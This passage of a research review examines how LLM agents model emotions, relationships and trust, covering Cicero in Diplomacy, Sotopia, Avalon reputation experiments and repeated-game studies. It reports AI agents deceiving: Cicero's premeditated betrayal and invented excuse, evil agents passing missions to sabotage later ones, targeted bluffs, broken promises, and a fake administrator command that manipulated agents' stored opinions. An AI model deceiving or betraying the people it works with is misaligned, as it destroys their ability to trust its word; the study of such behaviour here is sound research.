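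The agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, reproduced some broad patterns. For example, anger about the court ruling decreased with age, and sadness in response to the hotline increased. But the agents expressed too little anger overall.

The language model seems to be part of the cause. In this system, opposing an event raises an agent's stored anger, fear and sadness by the same amount. Yet when the researchers added these emotions and the agents' psychological traits to the prompts about the ruling, anger in the agents' posts fell from 0.23 to 0.10. Fear rose from 0.06 to 0.46 and sadness from 0.10 to 0.57. The model apparently turned some of the anger into milder emotions. If it does the same in a quarrel, A's record could contain anger at B that A's words hardly show.

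This tests the systems above only indirectly, because reacting to the news is different from reacting to a colleague. A click on Facebook's angry face is also a rough measure of anger.

### A separate record for every pair

Qi, Zhang and Yoon (2026), in *Agent Sociodrama*, avoid the problem of a single mood for everybody. Each agent has a general emotional state from 0 to 1 and, for every other agent, a record with three parts:

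- favourability, from -1 to 1;
- a status, which is neutral, ally, rival or enemy;
- a limited number of memories, each with an importance score.

After each round of conversation, a separate language model updates these records based on what each agent could observe. A private message from B to C therefore can't change A's opinion of B. One event can move favourability by at most 0.3.

Status changes more slowly. B becomes A's ally when A's favourability toward B reaches 0.55, a rival when it falls to -0.10, and an enemy at -0.50. In between, B keeps its old status. Suppose B is an ally at 0.6 and then lets A down three times, losing 0.3 each time. B is still an ally at 0.3 and 0.0, but becomes a rival at -0.3 and must then get back to 0.55 to be an ally again. A serious event such as a betrayal can override these thresholds and change the status at once.

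The records are only as accurate as the model's updates to them. Qi and colleagues asked thirteen people to judge 25 excerpts. In the 21 cases where most of them agreed on how a relationship had changed, the model's answer matched theirs 16 times. But the model rated relationships as improving in about 76% of updates, compared with about 40% for the human raters. This may help explain why average favourability was still positive, at 0.23, after a bitter dispute over a demolition.

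### Did the records help teams?

Qi and colleagues used the records to repair teams of four agents. After every 12 runs of a task, a language model read the transcripts and relationship records, identified who was being ignored or dominating, and changed some of the agents' personalities. It could do this up to three times. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a version that didn't update emotions or relationships.

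The table shows averages over six models for teams that began with four different personalities. In Student Council, members must share private information to find the best candidate. The negotiation is about a solar farm, and its score is the share of deals that nobody could improve without hurting someone else. In the two survival tasks, teams rank 15 items by usefulness, and lower scores are better.

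| Task | With social records: before → after changes | Without: before → after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Student Council, correct choices | 16.7% → 54.2% | 37.5% → 45.8% |
| Negotiation, efficient deals | 38.9% → 48.6% | 29.2% → 27.8% |
| Moon survival, error | 13.9 → 12.0 | 13.4 → 12.7 |
| Survival at sea, error | 23.8 → 17.2 | 24.0 → 21.0 |

The teams with social records finished ahead on all four tasks, and did so again when they started with randomly chosen personalities. But Qi and colleagues' most impressive figure, an 83.3-point gain, is misleading. GPT-5-mini with social records improved from 16.7% to 100% on Student Council, but without them it already scored 100% before any personalities were changed. The social simulation had lowered the team's score, and changing the personalities restored it.

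Their case study has the same problem. A team running on DeepSeek V4-Flash kept undervaluing Blake's argument for using a fuel can to signal for help. After three rounds of changes, which made Blake more assertive, the team's average error at sea fell from 21.8 to 11.3. That was still above the 10.8 at which the version without social records started.

Negotiation gives the best evidence that the records help, since teams with them did better both before and after the changes. This makes sense, because negotiators have conflicting interests and need to know who is willing to compromise. Even here, some of the benefit could come from different speaking rules. The version without records also made agents speak publicly in a fixed order, while the full version let them speak privately, stay silent or go first if they had something urgent to say. To test this, the researchers would have to keep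 the speaking rules the same and switch off only the updates.

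## Cicero: tying what an agent says to what it plans

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the European powers just before the First World War and compete for areas called supply centres. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so players constantly ask each other for help, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise.

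*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Meta's Cicero, the first program to play the game at human level. Its language model, which Meta trained further on 12.9 million messages from online games, had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Cicero is now dated, but its design shows clearly how an agent's messages can depend on its plans. Unlike Altera with Project Sid, Bakhtin and colleagues also measured how much this dependence reduces contradictions between messages and plans.

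### How a plan becomes a message

Cicero works in a loop:

1. **Predict.** A model trained to imitate human players estimates what each player will do, given the board, the recent moves and that player's conversation with Cicero. A planning algorithm then shifts the estimate toward moves that would benefit the player.
2. **Plan.** Cicero picks the orders with the best expected result against these predictions.
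3. **Choose an intent.** For each recipient, the intent combines Cicero's own planned orders with orders for the recipient. Cicero considers only orders that the recipient is likely to accept, and picks the ones that help Cicero most.
4. **Write.** The language model generates a message from the intent, the conversation and the state of the board.
5. **Filter.** Several checks reject messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position, for example by telling a player about a coming attack.

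Suppose Cicero plays Austria and plans to move its army from Vienna to Bohemia with support from an Italian army. The move and the support order are the intent, which the language model turns into a friendly request to Italy.

Cicero repeats the loop whenever it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation ends, it plays its latest plan.

To learn to write messages that match a plan, the language model needed examples of messages paired with the plans behind them. Players' final orders were a poor guide to those plans because people lie and change their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on conversations that seemed truthful and used it to label each message with the orders the message implied.

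Experts judged messages for 126 game situations. With intents, 93% of the messages were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% without. These figures are from before the filters were applied, which removed some but not all of the remaining contradictions.

### A reply that changes the plan

In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that is costing both of them. Cicero proposes to call it off. What it does next depends on England's reply:

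| England's reply | Cicero's prediction | Cicero's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel | England retreats (85%) | Pull the fleet back and start moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it expects a betrayal | England attacks (about 90%) | Attack Edinburgh and keep the armies on the coast |
| Agrees, if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving both would make France too vulnerable | Pull the fleet back but keep the armies on the coast |

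The prediction combines what people usually do after such a conversation with what would pay. In simplified form, the probability that England chooses action *a* is

$$P(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where τ is the imitation model's estimate, *Q* is what England can expect to gain, and λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to the imitation model. (The full algorithm repeats this step for both players, because what each can gain depends on the other.)

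With invented numbers, suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of retreating after a friendly reply and a 20% chance after a hostile one. Suppose also that attacking would gain England λ more than retreating, which multiplies the weight of an attack by *e*, or about 2.7. If France withdraws, it can expect a score of 30 if England retreats and 15 if England attacks. If France defends, it can expect 24 and 20 respectively.

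| | Friendly reply | Hostile reply |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model: England retreats | 80% | 20% |
| After allowing for England's gain | 60% | 8% |
| France's expected score if it withdraws | **24** | 16 |
| France's expected score if it defends | 22 | **20** |

France withdraws after the friendly reply and defends after the hostile one. But if attacking gained England three times as much, the chance of England retreating after the friendly reply would be only 17%, so France would defend after either reply.

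Cicero guards against lies this way rather than by predicting whether a message is deceptive, and it has no trust score for England. An earlier betrayal affects its predictions only through the conversation and recent moves that the imitation model takes as input.

Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and didn't model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its planning therefore didn't explicitly include the kind of reasoning that leads selfish agents to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

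### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

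The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the players didn't know that one of their opponents in these games was a program. None of their messages during the games suggested that they had noticed.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that controlling the dialogue through plans had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed this with examples from games:

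- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It explained that it had expected Russia to betray it.
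- After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The loop can lead Cicero to betray another player without lying. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to withdraw and truthfully tells England so. Germany then offers to join an attack on England. Cicero runs the loop again, finds that attacking now has a better expected result, and attacks. Nothing in the loop makes it warn England, and the filter would probably block a warning, since England would use it to defend itself.

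When Cicero chose its own orders, it gave some weight to consistency with the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues made this weight smaller than the one they used to predict other players, so that Cicero could deviate when a better move was available.

Replanning could explain the agreement about troops, but it fits the North Sea case less well, because Cicero reassured England after making the plan with Germany. *AI Deception* therefore calls that case premeditated. Another possible explanation is that a promise about what France would do if someone invaded reflects what people typically say in that position. Cicero's planning produced only the current turn's orders in an intent, and a model that imitates people supplied the orders for later turns. The messages alone can't settle this, but the logged intents would help.

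The girlfriend is easier to explain. Intents contain only moves, so they place no limit on what Cicero makes up about its private life.

The designers' method made Cicero's statements about its current orders more truthful, but it did not make Cicero keep its promises. *AI Deception* also quotes one designer's claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. This is misleading even if every promise was sincere, because an ally who loses territory is harmed whether or not Cicero meant the promise when it made it. To prevent this kind of betrayal, an agent would have to store its promises and either keep them or tell its partner before breaking them.

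The transcripts are hand-picked, so they don't show how often Cicero broke its commitments. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 new games, each with two to four people and with Cicero in the remaining seats. A program compared what players said they would do with what they did, and flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of people's messages to each other.

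That makes Cicero look more reliable than people, but it also sent almost twice as many messages per game. Each Cicero player had about 1.3 flagged commitments per game, and each person had about 1.4. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the flagging program missed betrayals of general agreements such as alliances. The data therefore don't show whether Cicero was more or less reliable than people.

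The players themselves suspected Cicero more. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor judges. They admitted to 45 lies in their messages to each other, and the recipients spotted only five of them. (*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a different kind of lie detector, which reuses a model from Cicero that estimates what each player stands to gain, and flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive.)

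People also lied to Cicero more than to each other, in about 5% of messages compared with 2%. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge. If so, an agent that doesn't track who has cheated it may be cheated more often.

### Talk and tactics

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it was less persuasive than people. They had every player enter planned orders before negotiating. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that hadn't been in those orders.

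| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Part of this gap may come from Cicero's design, which favors requests for moves the recipient is already likely to make. A move the recipient had planned anyway can't count as persuasion.

In a separate experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, only three of the copies could send messages. Some of these used full English, some could only discuss moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The copies that could only discuss moves did best, but they ended with only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres.

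Together, these results suggest that Cicero won mostly through tactics. They don't prove that it could have beaten people without talking, because people may react to silence or nonsense differently from copies of Cicero. People might, for example, gang up on a player who never answers.

The players in these games knew that a program was taking part, and they became fairly good at recognising it. Cicero may therefore have passed as human in 2022 partly because nobody was looking for a program.

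### General-purpose models at the same board

Meta built Cicero for Diplomacy alone. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could play the game without special training. Its software describes the board in text and gives each agent a private diary. It also labels how each agent regards every other player, as enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally, and updates these labels after each round of negotiation. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could finish a game. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

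Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral Small. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, and the other players remained unusually friendly toward it even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships also held o3 back by making it reluctant to attack its allies. When they banned negotiation, its lead over Kimi K2, the runner-up, grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. This fits their suspicion, but the 0.65-point lead was statistically very uncertain, so the growth could be chance. They could have tested this more directly by changing o3's labels from "ally" to "neutral" and replaying the same turn.

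For four models, they also used GPT-4o to find promises and check whether the models kept them in their next orders. The table shows the share of promises each model broke over eight games.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Not to attack | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| To attack together | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
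| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

The overall average ranged from 35% for Gemini to 51% for Kimi. Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals, and suggest that the models break the promises that would limit them most. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern may be that the models made mistakes when writing orders. A player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correct order, and these models often got support orders wrong. If a model tried to help but wrote an illegal order, that would still count as a betrayal.

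The percentages also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all its messages, including those that promised nothing.

The stored labels were easy to manipulate. In another experiment, the other players, all running on Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change this. Lies improved Turkey's standing in 11% of attempts. A fake administrator command improved it in 31%, although nobody had told the recipients to obey such commands. An agent that revises its view of others after reading their messages therefore needs protection against messages written to change that view.

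### Sotopia: scoring a conversation

Success in most conversations can't be measured by counting supply centres, as it can in Diplomacy. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents in everyday situations, such as two friends camping on a cold night with one blanket. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Two agents each get a character and a private goal, then talk, gesture or act for up to 20 turns.

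The characters can be family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers, and their relationship determines what each agent knows about the other at the start. Family, friends and partners see each other's full profile except for secrets, acquaintances see a few facts such as occupation, and strangers see nothing.

Afterwards, a language model scores each agent on seven scales:

| Scale | Range |
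|---|---|
| Reaching its goal | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 |
| Gaining new and important information | 0 to 10 |
| Relationship | -5 to 5 |
| Money and other material benefits | -5 to 5 |
| Keeping secrets | -10 to 0 |
| Following social rules and laws | -10 to 0 |

The relationship score is negative if the conversation damaged the relationship and positive if it improved it. The judge also considers any effect on the agent's status or reputation. When language models played the characters, GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at 0.71 for goals and 0.56 for relationships, but only 0.22 for secrets.

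The relationship score covers a single conversation. An agent that makes a promise and would break it the next day can still score well. (A later version, Lifelong-Sotopia, links conversations into a longer history.)

### ToMAgent: learning which guesses help

Cicero predicts its partner's moves, but in Sotopia there is no fixed list of moves to predict. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained small language models to write down guesses about what both sides believe, want, intend, feel and know before they speak. They call the result ToMAgent, after theory of mind. (The paper appeared at ACL, a conference on language technology, in July 2026.)

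They produced the training examples as follows:

1. Take the first few turns of a conversation.
2. Have the model write two different guesses about the mental states involved, and two possible messages for each guess.
3. Simulate up to four more turns after each message, with another language model as the partner.
4. Have a judge score how far each side reached its goal, from 0 to 10.
5. Keep the guesses and messages whose average score for the two sides is at least 9, or the best one if none reaches 9.
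6. Train the model to produce both the guess and the message.

After training, the model no longer runs simulations. It writes a guess, then a message based on it.

The table shows relationship and goal scores, in that order, on the 14 hardest scenarios. Both agents in each conversation used the same version of the model.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.18, 4.96 | 0.58, 5.26 | -1.59, 4.22 |
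| Told to write guesses, no training | 1.04, 5.27 | 2.17, 5.86 | -0.52, 4.80 |
| Trained on messages only | 1.22, 5.23 | 1.36, 5.70 | -0.35, 4.85 |
| ToMAgent | 1.90, 5.88 | 2.33, 6.32 | 1.27, 5.68 |

ToMAgent did best on both scores with all three models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, just asking for guesses produced most of the gain in the relationship score, while Llama's relationship score rose above zero only with the training.

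These results are good evidence that writing about mental states before speaking helps small models. They are weaker evidence that the benefit comes from the guesses about the partner, because Hwang and colleagues didn't test a version in which the model wrote an equally long note about something else, such as its own strategy. Their procedure also selects guesses for being useful, so a false guess that leads to a good compromise goes into the training data. They say they don't aim to recover one true mental state.

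In the sample conversation, Sophia wants to sell the rights to her play to Miles, who has a limited budget. With the original model, she haggles over the price without reaching a deal. ToMAgent generates a note that Miles probably wants a way around his financial limits, and has Sophia suggest starting with a few community performances. This is a better idea, but the guess behind it was easy because Miles had just mentioned his budget.

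The agent itself benefited less consistently when its partner was an ordinary, untrained model. Compared with agents that wrote guesses without training, the 7-billion-parameter ToMAgent reached its own goal more fully with three of four partners and did equally well with the fourth. The 3-billion-parameter version did better with two and worse with two.

The scores also depend on which language model acts as judge. Four judges gave the same conversations by the larger Qwen ToMAgent average relationship scores between 1.15 and 2.87, although all four rated it above the original model. *SOTOPIA-π*, which also trained agents for this benchmark, reports that such judges tend to overestimate agents trained for social interaction. Hwang and colleagues had three people check the main judge's reasoning on 25 conversations. The three mostly found it valid, but checking reasoning is easier than scoring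 a conversation independently.

Reaching a goal and protecting a relationship don't always go together. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, trained an agent to reach its goals in fewer words. Across all 90 scenarios it had the highest goal score of the eight methods they compared, 5.6, but its relationship score was only 0.8. A rival method scored 5.3 and 1.5. (They used a different judge, so these numbers can't be compared with ToMAgent's.)

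ToMAgent's training gives the partner some protection, because a message that helps one side and ruins the other gets a low average score. Hwang and colleagues warn that people could use the same ability for scams or political manipulation. An operator who wanted to do so could change step 5 to count only the agent's own goal, and the model would then learn whichever guesses helped it reach that goal.

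## Repeated games of Avalon: reputations among language models

The board game Avalon gives players time to earn trust and then abuse it, unlike a single Sotopia conversation. In the five-player version, three players are secretly good and two are evil. The evil players know each other's identities. Merlin, one of the good players, also knows who is evil, but has to guide the others without revealing his role.

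The game has up to five missions. For each one, a leader proposes a team of two or three players, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. Members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Good players must choose success, and a single choice of failure makes the mission fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. Good wins if three succeed, unless the evil side then correctly guesses who Merlin is. Evil players therefore need the others to trust them enough to let them onto teams.

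Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games between agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the longest series, the same five agents (Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve) played 50 games in a row. The program assigned new roles at random before each game and revealed them all afterwards. Each agent then wrote an assessment of its own play and a short note about every other player. Its prompt for the next game included its last three self-assessments and its accumulated notes on the others.

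All five agents used the same model and the same instructions for each role. At first they differed only in name and speaking order. Any distinct character Charlie later seemed to have must have come from these differences, the notes or chance.

### One player, two descriptions

The notes described the same player differently depending on the role that player had just played. The table shows how often two common words appeared in notes about three of the players.

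| Player | "Straightforward" when good | "Straightforward" when evil | "Subtle" when good | "Subtle" when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

A player is evil in about 40% of games, so if Bob's role made no difference, about 11 of his 27 "straightforwards" should have come from games he played as evil.

A reputation that depends on role can be more useful than a single trust score. Suppose that Charlie is good, so that two of the other four players are evil and Bob has a 50% chance of being one of them. Charlie remembers that Bob proposes a cautious team in 60% of the games in which he is evil, and in 20% of those in which he is good. (These percentages are invented.) If Bob now proposes a cautious team, the chance that he is evil rises to

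$$\frac{0.5\cdot 0.6}{0.5\cdot 0.6+0.5\cdot 0.2}=0.75$$

The word counts don't show that the agents could do this, because the agents wrote their notes after learning the roles. It is easy to call Bob subtle once you know he was hiding something. A better test would have the agents write their notes before the roles are revealed. Even if the words still differed, Charlie might not need separate notes on Bob. The players are copies of one model, so whatever gives Bob away probably gives Alice away too, and one general note on how evil players behave could work just as well.

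The evidence for stable individual reputations is weaker. Ellawela emphasises that Charlie was called "subtle" 38 times, more than anyone else, but Diana was close behind with 35. The other four agents wrote about 200 notes on each player over the series, so the word appeared in at most a fifth of the notes on either player.

The agents brought up past games when they argued about teams. In game 23, Eve preferred Alice and Bob for the first mission because they had played more conservatively in past games. A keyword search found 105 such references. Some may be false hits, because the keywords included "usually" and "previous", which can refer to an earlier mission in the same game. Fifty games contain at least 750 discussion messages, so at most one message in seven mentioned past games. An agent can also rely on its notes without mentioning them.

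### Did a good name earn team places?

To measure reputation, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana together got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference is 38% excluding the places that leaders gave themselves.

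If the leaders chose Alice because she had been good in earlier games, they were mistaken. Two of the five players are evil in every game, whatever happened in the last one, so Alice was as likely as Eve to be evil in game 21. Leaders can use past games to interpret what Alice does in the current one, but not to predict which side she is on before she acts.

Alice's good reputation may have been partly luck. In the table above, 71 of the 73 uses of "straightforward" went to players on the good side, so a player who happened to draw good roles more often would receive more praise. Over 20 games, each player is good 12 times on average, but the luckiest of the five will typically be good in five or six more games than the unluckiest. The five players received 259 positive words in total. If all of these went to good players, each player received about 4.3 per game on the good side, and a rough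 estimate is that luck alone would produce a gap of about 25 words between the top and bottom players. The actual gap between Alice and Eve was 47. Comparing how many games each of them played on the good side would show how much of that gap came from luck.

The model may also favor some names over others, or tend to pick those that come first in a list. This can be checked easily against the study's ten five-player games without memory. If players called Alice and Diana also got more places in those games, the notes are not the reason.

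The comparison is based on four players in a single series, and their team places weren't independent of each other. A player on a successful team gets better notes, which can lead to more places and more good notes. Testing whether the notes caused the difference would require swapping Alice's and Eve's notes after game 20 and replaying the remaining games, preferably many times.

Some of the agents saw the problem. In game 35, Bob objected to a familiar pair, saying that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if either had drawn an evil role this time. Eve agreed and suggested Bob and Charlie for a fresh start. They were right, although Bob and Eve had the worst reputations and therefore the most to gain from ignoring the past. An evil player would also have had good reason to make the same argument. According to Ellawela, this caution later became standard practice. If so, Alice and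 Diana's advantage should have shrunk toward the end, but this can't be checked from the published total, which combines games 21 to 50.

### Passing a mission in order to sabotage a later one

If an evil player sabotages a two-person mission, its good teammate knows who did it. The evil player can let the mission succeed instead, which keeps its role hidden and may get it onto a later team.

In a separate set of 18 games, Ellawela varied how long GPT-5.1 reasoned before each decision. The average was 7.5 seconds at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high.

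| Five-player games | Games in which evil players passed early missions |
|---|---|
| Low effort | 0 of 6 |
| Medium effort | 5 of 6 |
| High effort | 4 of 6 |
| Low effort, from the other sets | 27 of 76 |

The paper's headline result is that evil players built trust this way in 75% of games with more reasoning and 36% of games with less. The first figure combines the medium- and high-effort games from one set, but the second comes from the other sets, which included some games without memory. None of the six low-effort games in the same set as the first figure contained such a case. That may have been chance, since it would happen about 7% of the time if the true rate were 36%.

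The number 76 is also puzzling, because the other sets contain only 70 five-player games. The six low-effort games may have been counted in both rows. If so, the rate in the other sets was 27 of 70, or 39%.

More reasoning probably makes early passing more common, but twelve games are too few to tell by how much, and the rate didn't rise further between medium and high effort. The agents also remembered earlier games in this set, so they could have noted one agent's successful trick and copied it. If so, the twelve games provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would.

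*AVCORP* (2026), a study of lie detection in Avalon, describes passing early quests as an ordinary way for evil players to maintain their cover. The agents' instructions also told evil players to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, and to choose success or failure strategically. The experiment is therefore evidence that GPT-5.1 can time a betrayal when its role calls for one, but it doesn't show whether the model would betray anyone without such a role.

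Delaying sabotage is not always wise either. In one medium-effort game, Eve passed the first and third missions before sabotaging a later one. If the first and third missions both succeeded, her side could win only by making the other three fail or by identifying Merlin.

### What memory gives a deceiver

Waiting to sabotage helps Eve only if the other players remember the missions she passed. If agents remember past behaviour, a deceiver can behave well now to gain access later, like a seller who makes fifty honest sales before a fraud. An agent that passes a trial period may therefore be safe, or it may be waiting for a more important job to sabotage.

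In these games, an agent can prepare a betrayal only within a single game, because it doesn't know which side it will be on in the next. An agent that kept the same hidden goal throughout could spend ten games preparing a betrayal in the eleventh.

Agents can also learn to deceive from their memory of past games. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) modifies another hidden-role game by adding a role that rewards deception, and lets agents keep a file of lessons between games. DeepSeek-V3.1 recorded increasingly elaborate deception strategies in its file.

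In poker, a record of past play can help an agent choose whom to bluff. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet play 100 hands at a time. Agents that could keep notes on their opponents made targeted bluffs, aimed at a particular player's habits, in 18.2% of hands if they also had strategy advice and in 11.6% if they didn't. One agent, for example, noted that a player called Doyle folded under pressure, then kept raising with a weak hand until he folded. Agents without notes also bluffed, but none of their bluffs counted as targeted. This is partly because Lin and Hou classed a bluff as targeted only if the agent's model of the opponent explained it.

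Only 55.4% of the labels in the notes matched how the opponent deviated from the rest of the table, which is not reliably better than chance. As in Avalon, the players were copies of one model, so there may have been little real difference between them to record.

Both good and evil players remember past games. Ellawela ran two matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, and evil won 48 of the 60 games without memory and 40 with it. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that memory helps the good players more.

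Other studies have found similar effects. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents in a game about shared resources could see how often their neighbours' announcements of attacks had matched their actions. The agents lied even without permission, but showing them this record, together with information about the state of the resource, reduced its depletion. In *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long working relationships, sustained deception lowered a supervisor's trust even when the work still looked good.

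### Betrayal in other repeated games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a case of trust followed by betrayal in 21 simulated crises, where language models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

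In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through and predicted a conventional attack.

Payne interprets Claude's early reliability as deliberate trust-building. But the reasoning quoted for the later escalation is about a desperate military position and doesn't mention a plan to exploit trust. GPT-5.2's restraint may also have been sincere until the deadline made defeat likely. To tell a planned betrayal from a change of mind, one would look for the plan in the model's private reasoning from the early turns.

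A known final round can have the same effect as a deadline. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on thousands of ten-round games. Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation in their reasoning through round nine, then switched to strategy and defection in round ten. Some other models mostly kept cooperating to the end. Human cooperation typically falls to between 10% and 20% in the last round of such games.

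*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general pattern of building trust first. Groups of five agents played six kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made one. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and saw these ratings when it planned the next round.

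Many agents broke their word immediately. In a game where diners split the bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round, but only 6% of the time in the second. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke their word at least 97% of the time at the start and at most 10% of the time by the end. As Claude kept its word more often, its average trust in the other players rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

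Broken announcements became more common over time in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game. This was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player has to accept a loss to save the group. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game matched a private plan to deceive, so even this apparent case of trust followed by betrayal was mostly unplanned, at least according to what the model wrote.

Agents can also go back on what they announced without hurting anyone. Llama 4 Maverick's agents kept saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole table better off.

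Models differ too much in their willingness to deceive for GPT-5.1 to represent them all. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a one-off game in which one agent knows which room is deadly, the share of informed agents that deceived the others ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

### Making betrayal unprofitable

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to protect buyers that doesn't depend on the seller's record. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers in a simulated market. When ratings were the only check on sellers, every seller said, when asked, that it planned to exploit the end of the game. Stated plans are weaker evidence than actions, though, and low-quality goods were most common in the first round, then levelled off with no surge at the end.

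To reduce fraud, sellers could choose to guarantee their claims with a deposit. A seller makes $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. But if the seller has staked $8 on the false claim and a buyer successfully challenges it, the seller loses $2 instead. In the markets that offered this option, the average number of fraudulent sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0, and both sellers and buyers earned more.

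This result was an average over five runs, and the guarantee worked less well when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. The guarantee also works only if somebody can check the seller's claim after the sale. A deposit can cover the quality of a product, but it is harder to design one for an agent that has had access to a company's systems for a year and might misuse that access.

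## When a longer history makes agents worse partners

A longer memory makes cheats easier to recognise in Avalon and in online markets, which seems like an advantage. But a language model has to reread its memories before every decision, and they can distract it from the matter at hand or keep an old quarrel going.

Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, studied this over a long acquaintance. A Sotopia test is a single conversation between two agents with private goals. Goel and Zhu put 40 such conversations in a row for the same two characters, who might choose a film in one and argue about a charity donation in another. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which are now old. They remembered earlier episodes in one of two ways:

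- as complete transcripts, including the agent's goals at the time;
- as a summary of 200 to 300 words per episode, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics either side used, and what the agent learned about the other character.

When agents were given transcripts of earlier episodes, their believability and goal scores both fell over successive episodes, most steeply for GPT-4o. Agents confused themselves with their partners or pursued goals left over from earlier episodes. Goel and Zhu scored believability harshly, deducting 5 of the 10 points for each of eight listed faults, so two faults were enough for a zero. They added the list after noticing that GPT-4, the judge, was too generous in later episodes. The goal score has no such penalty, so harsh deductions don't explain its fall.

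With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed near the top of both scales, and Llama declined much less. GPT-4o did best with summaries of about 300 words per episode, worse with 50, and worst with 1,000.

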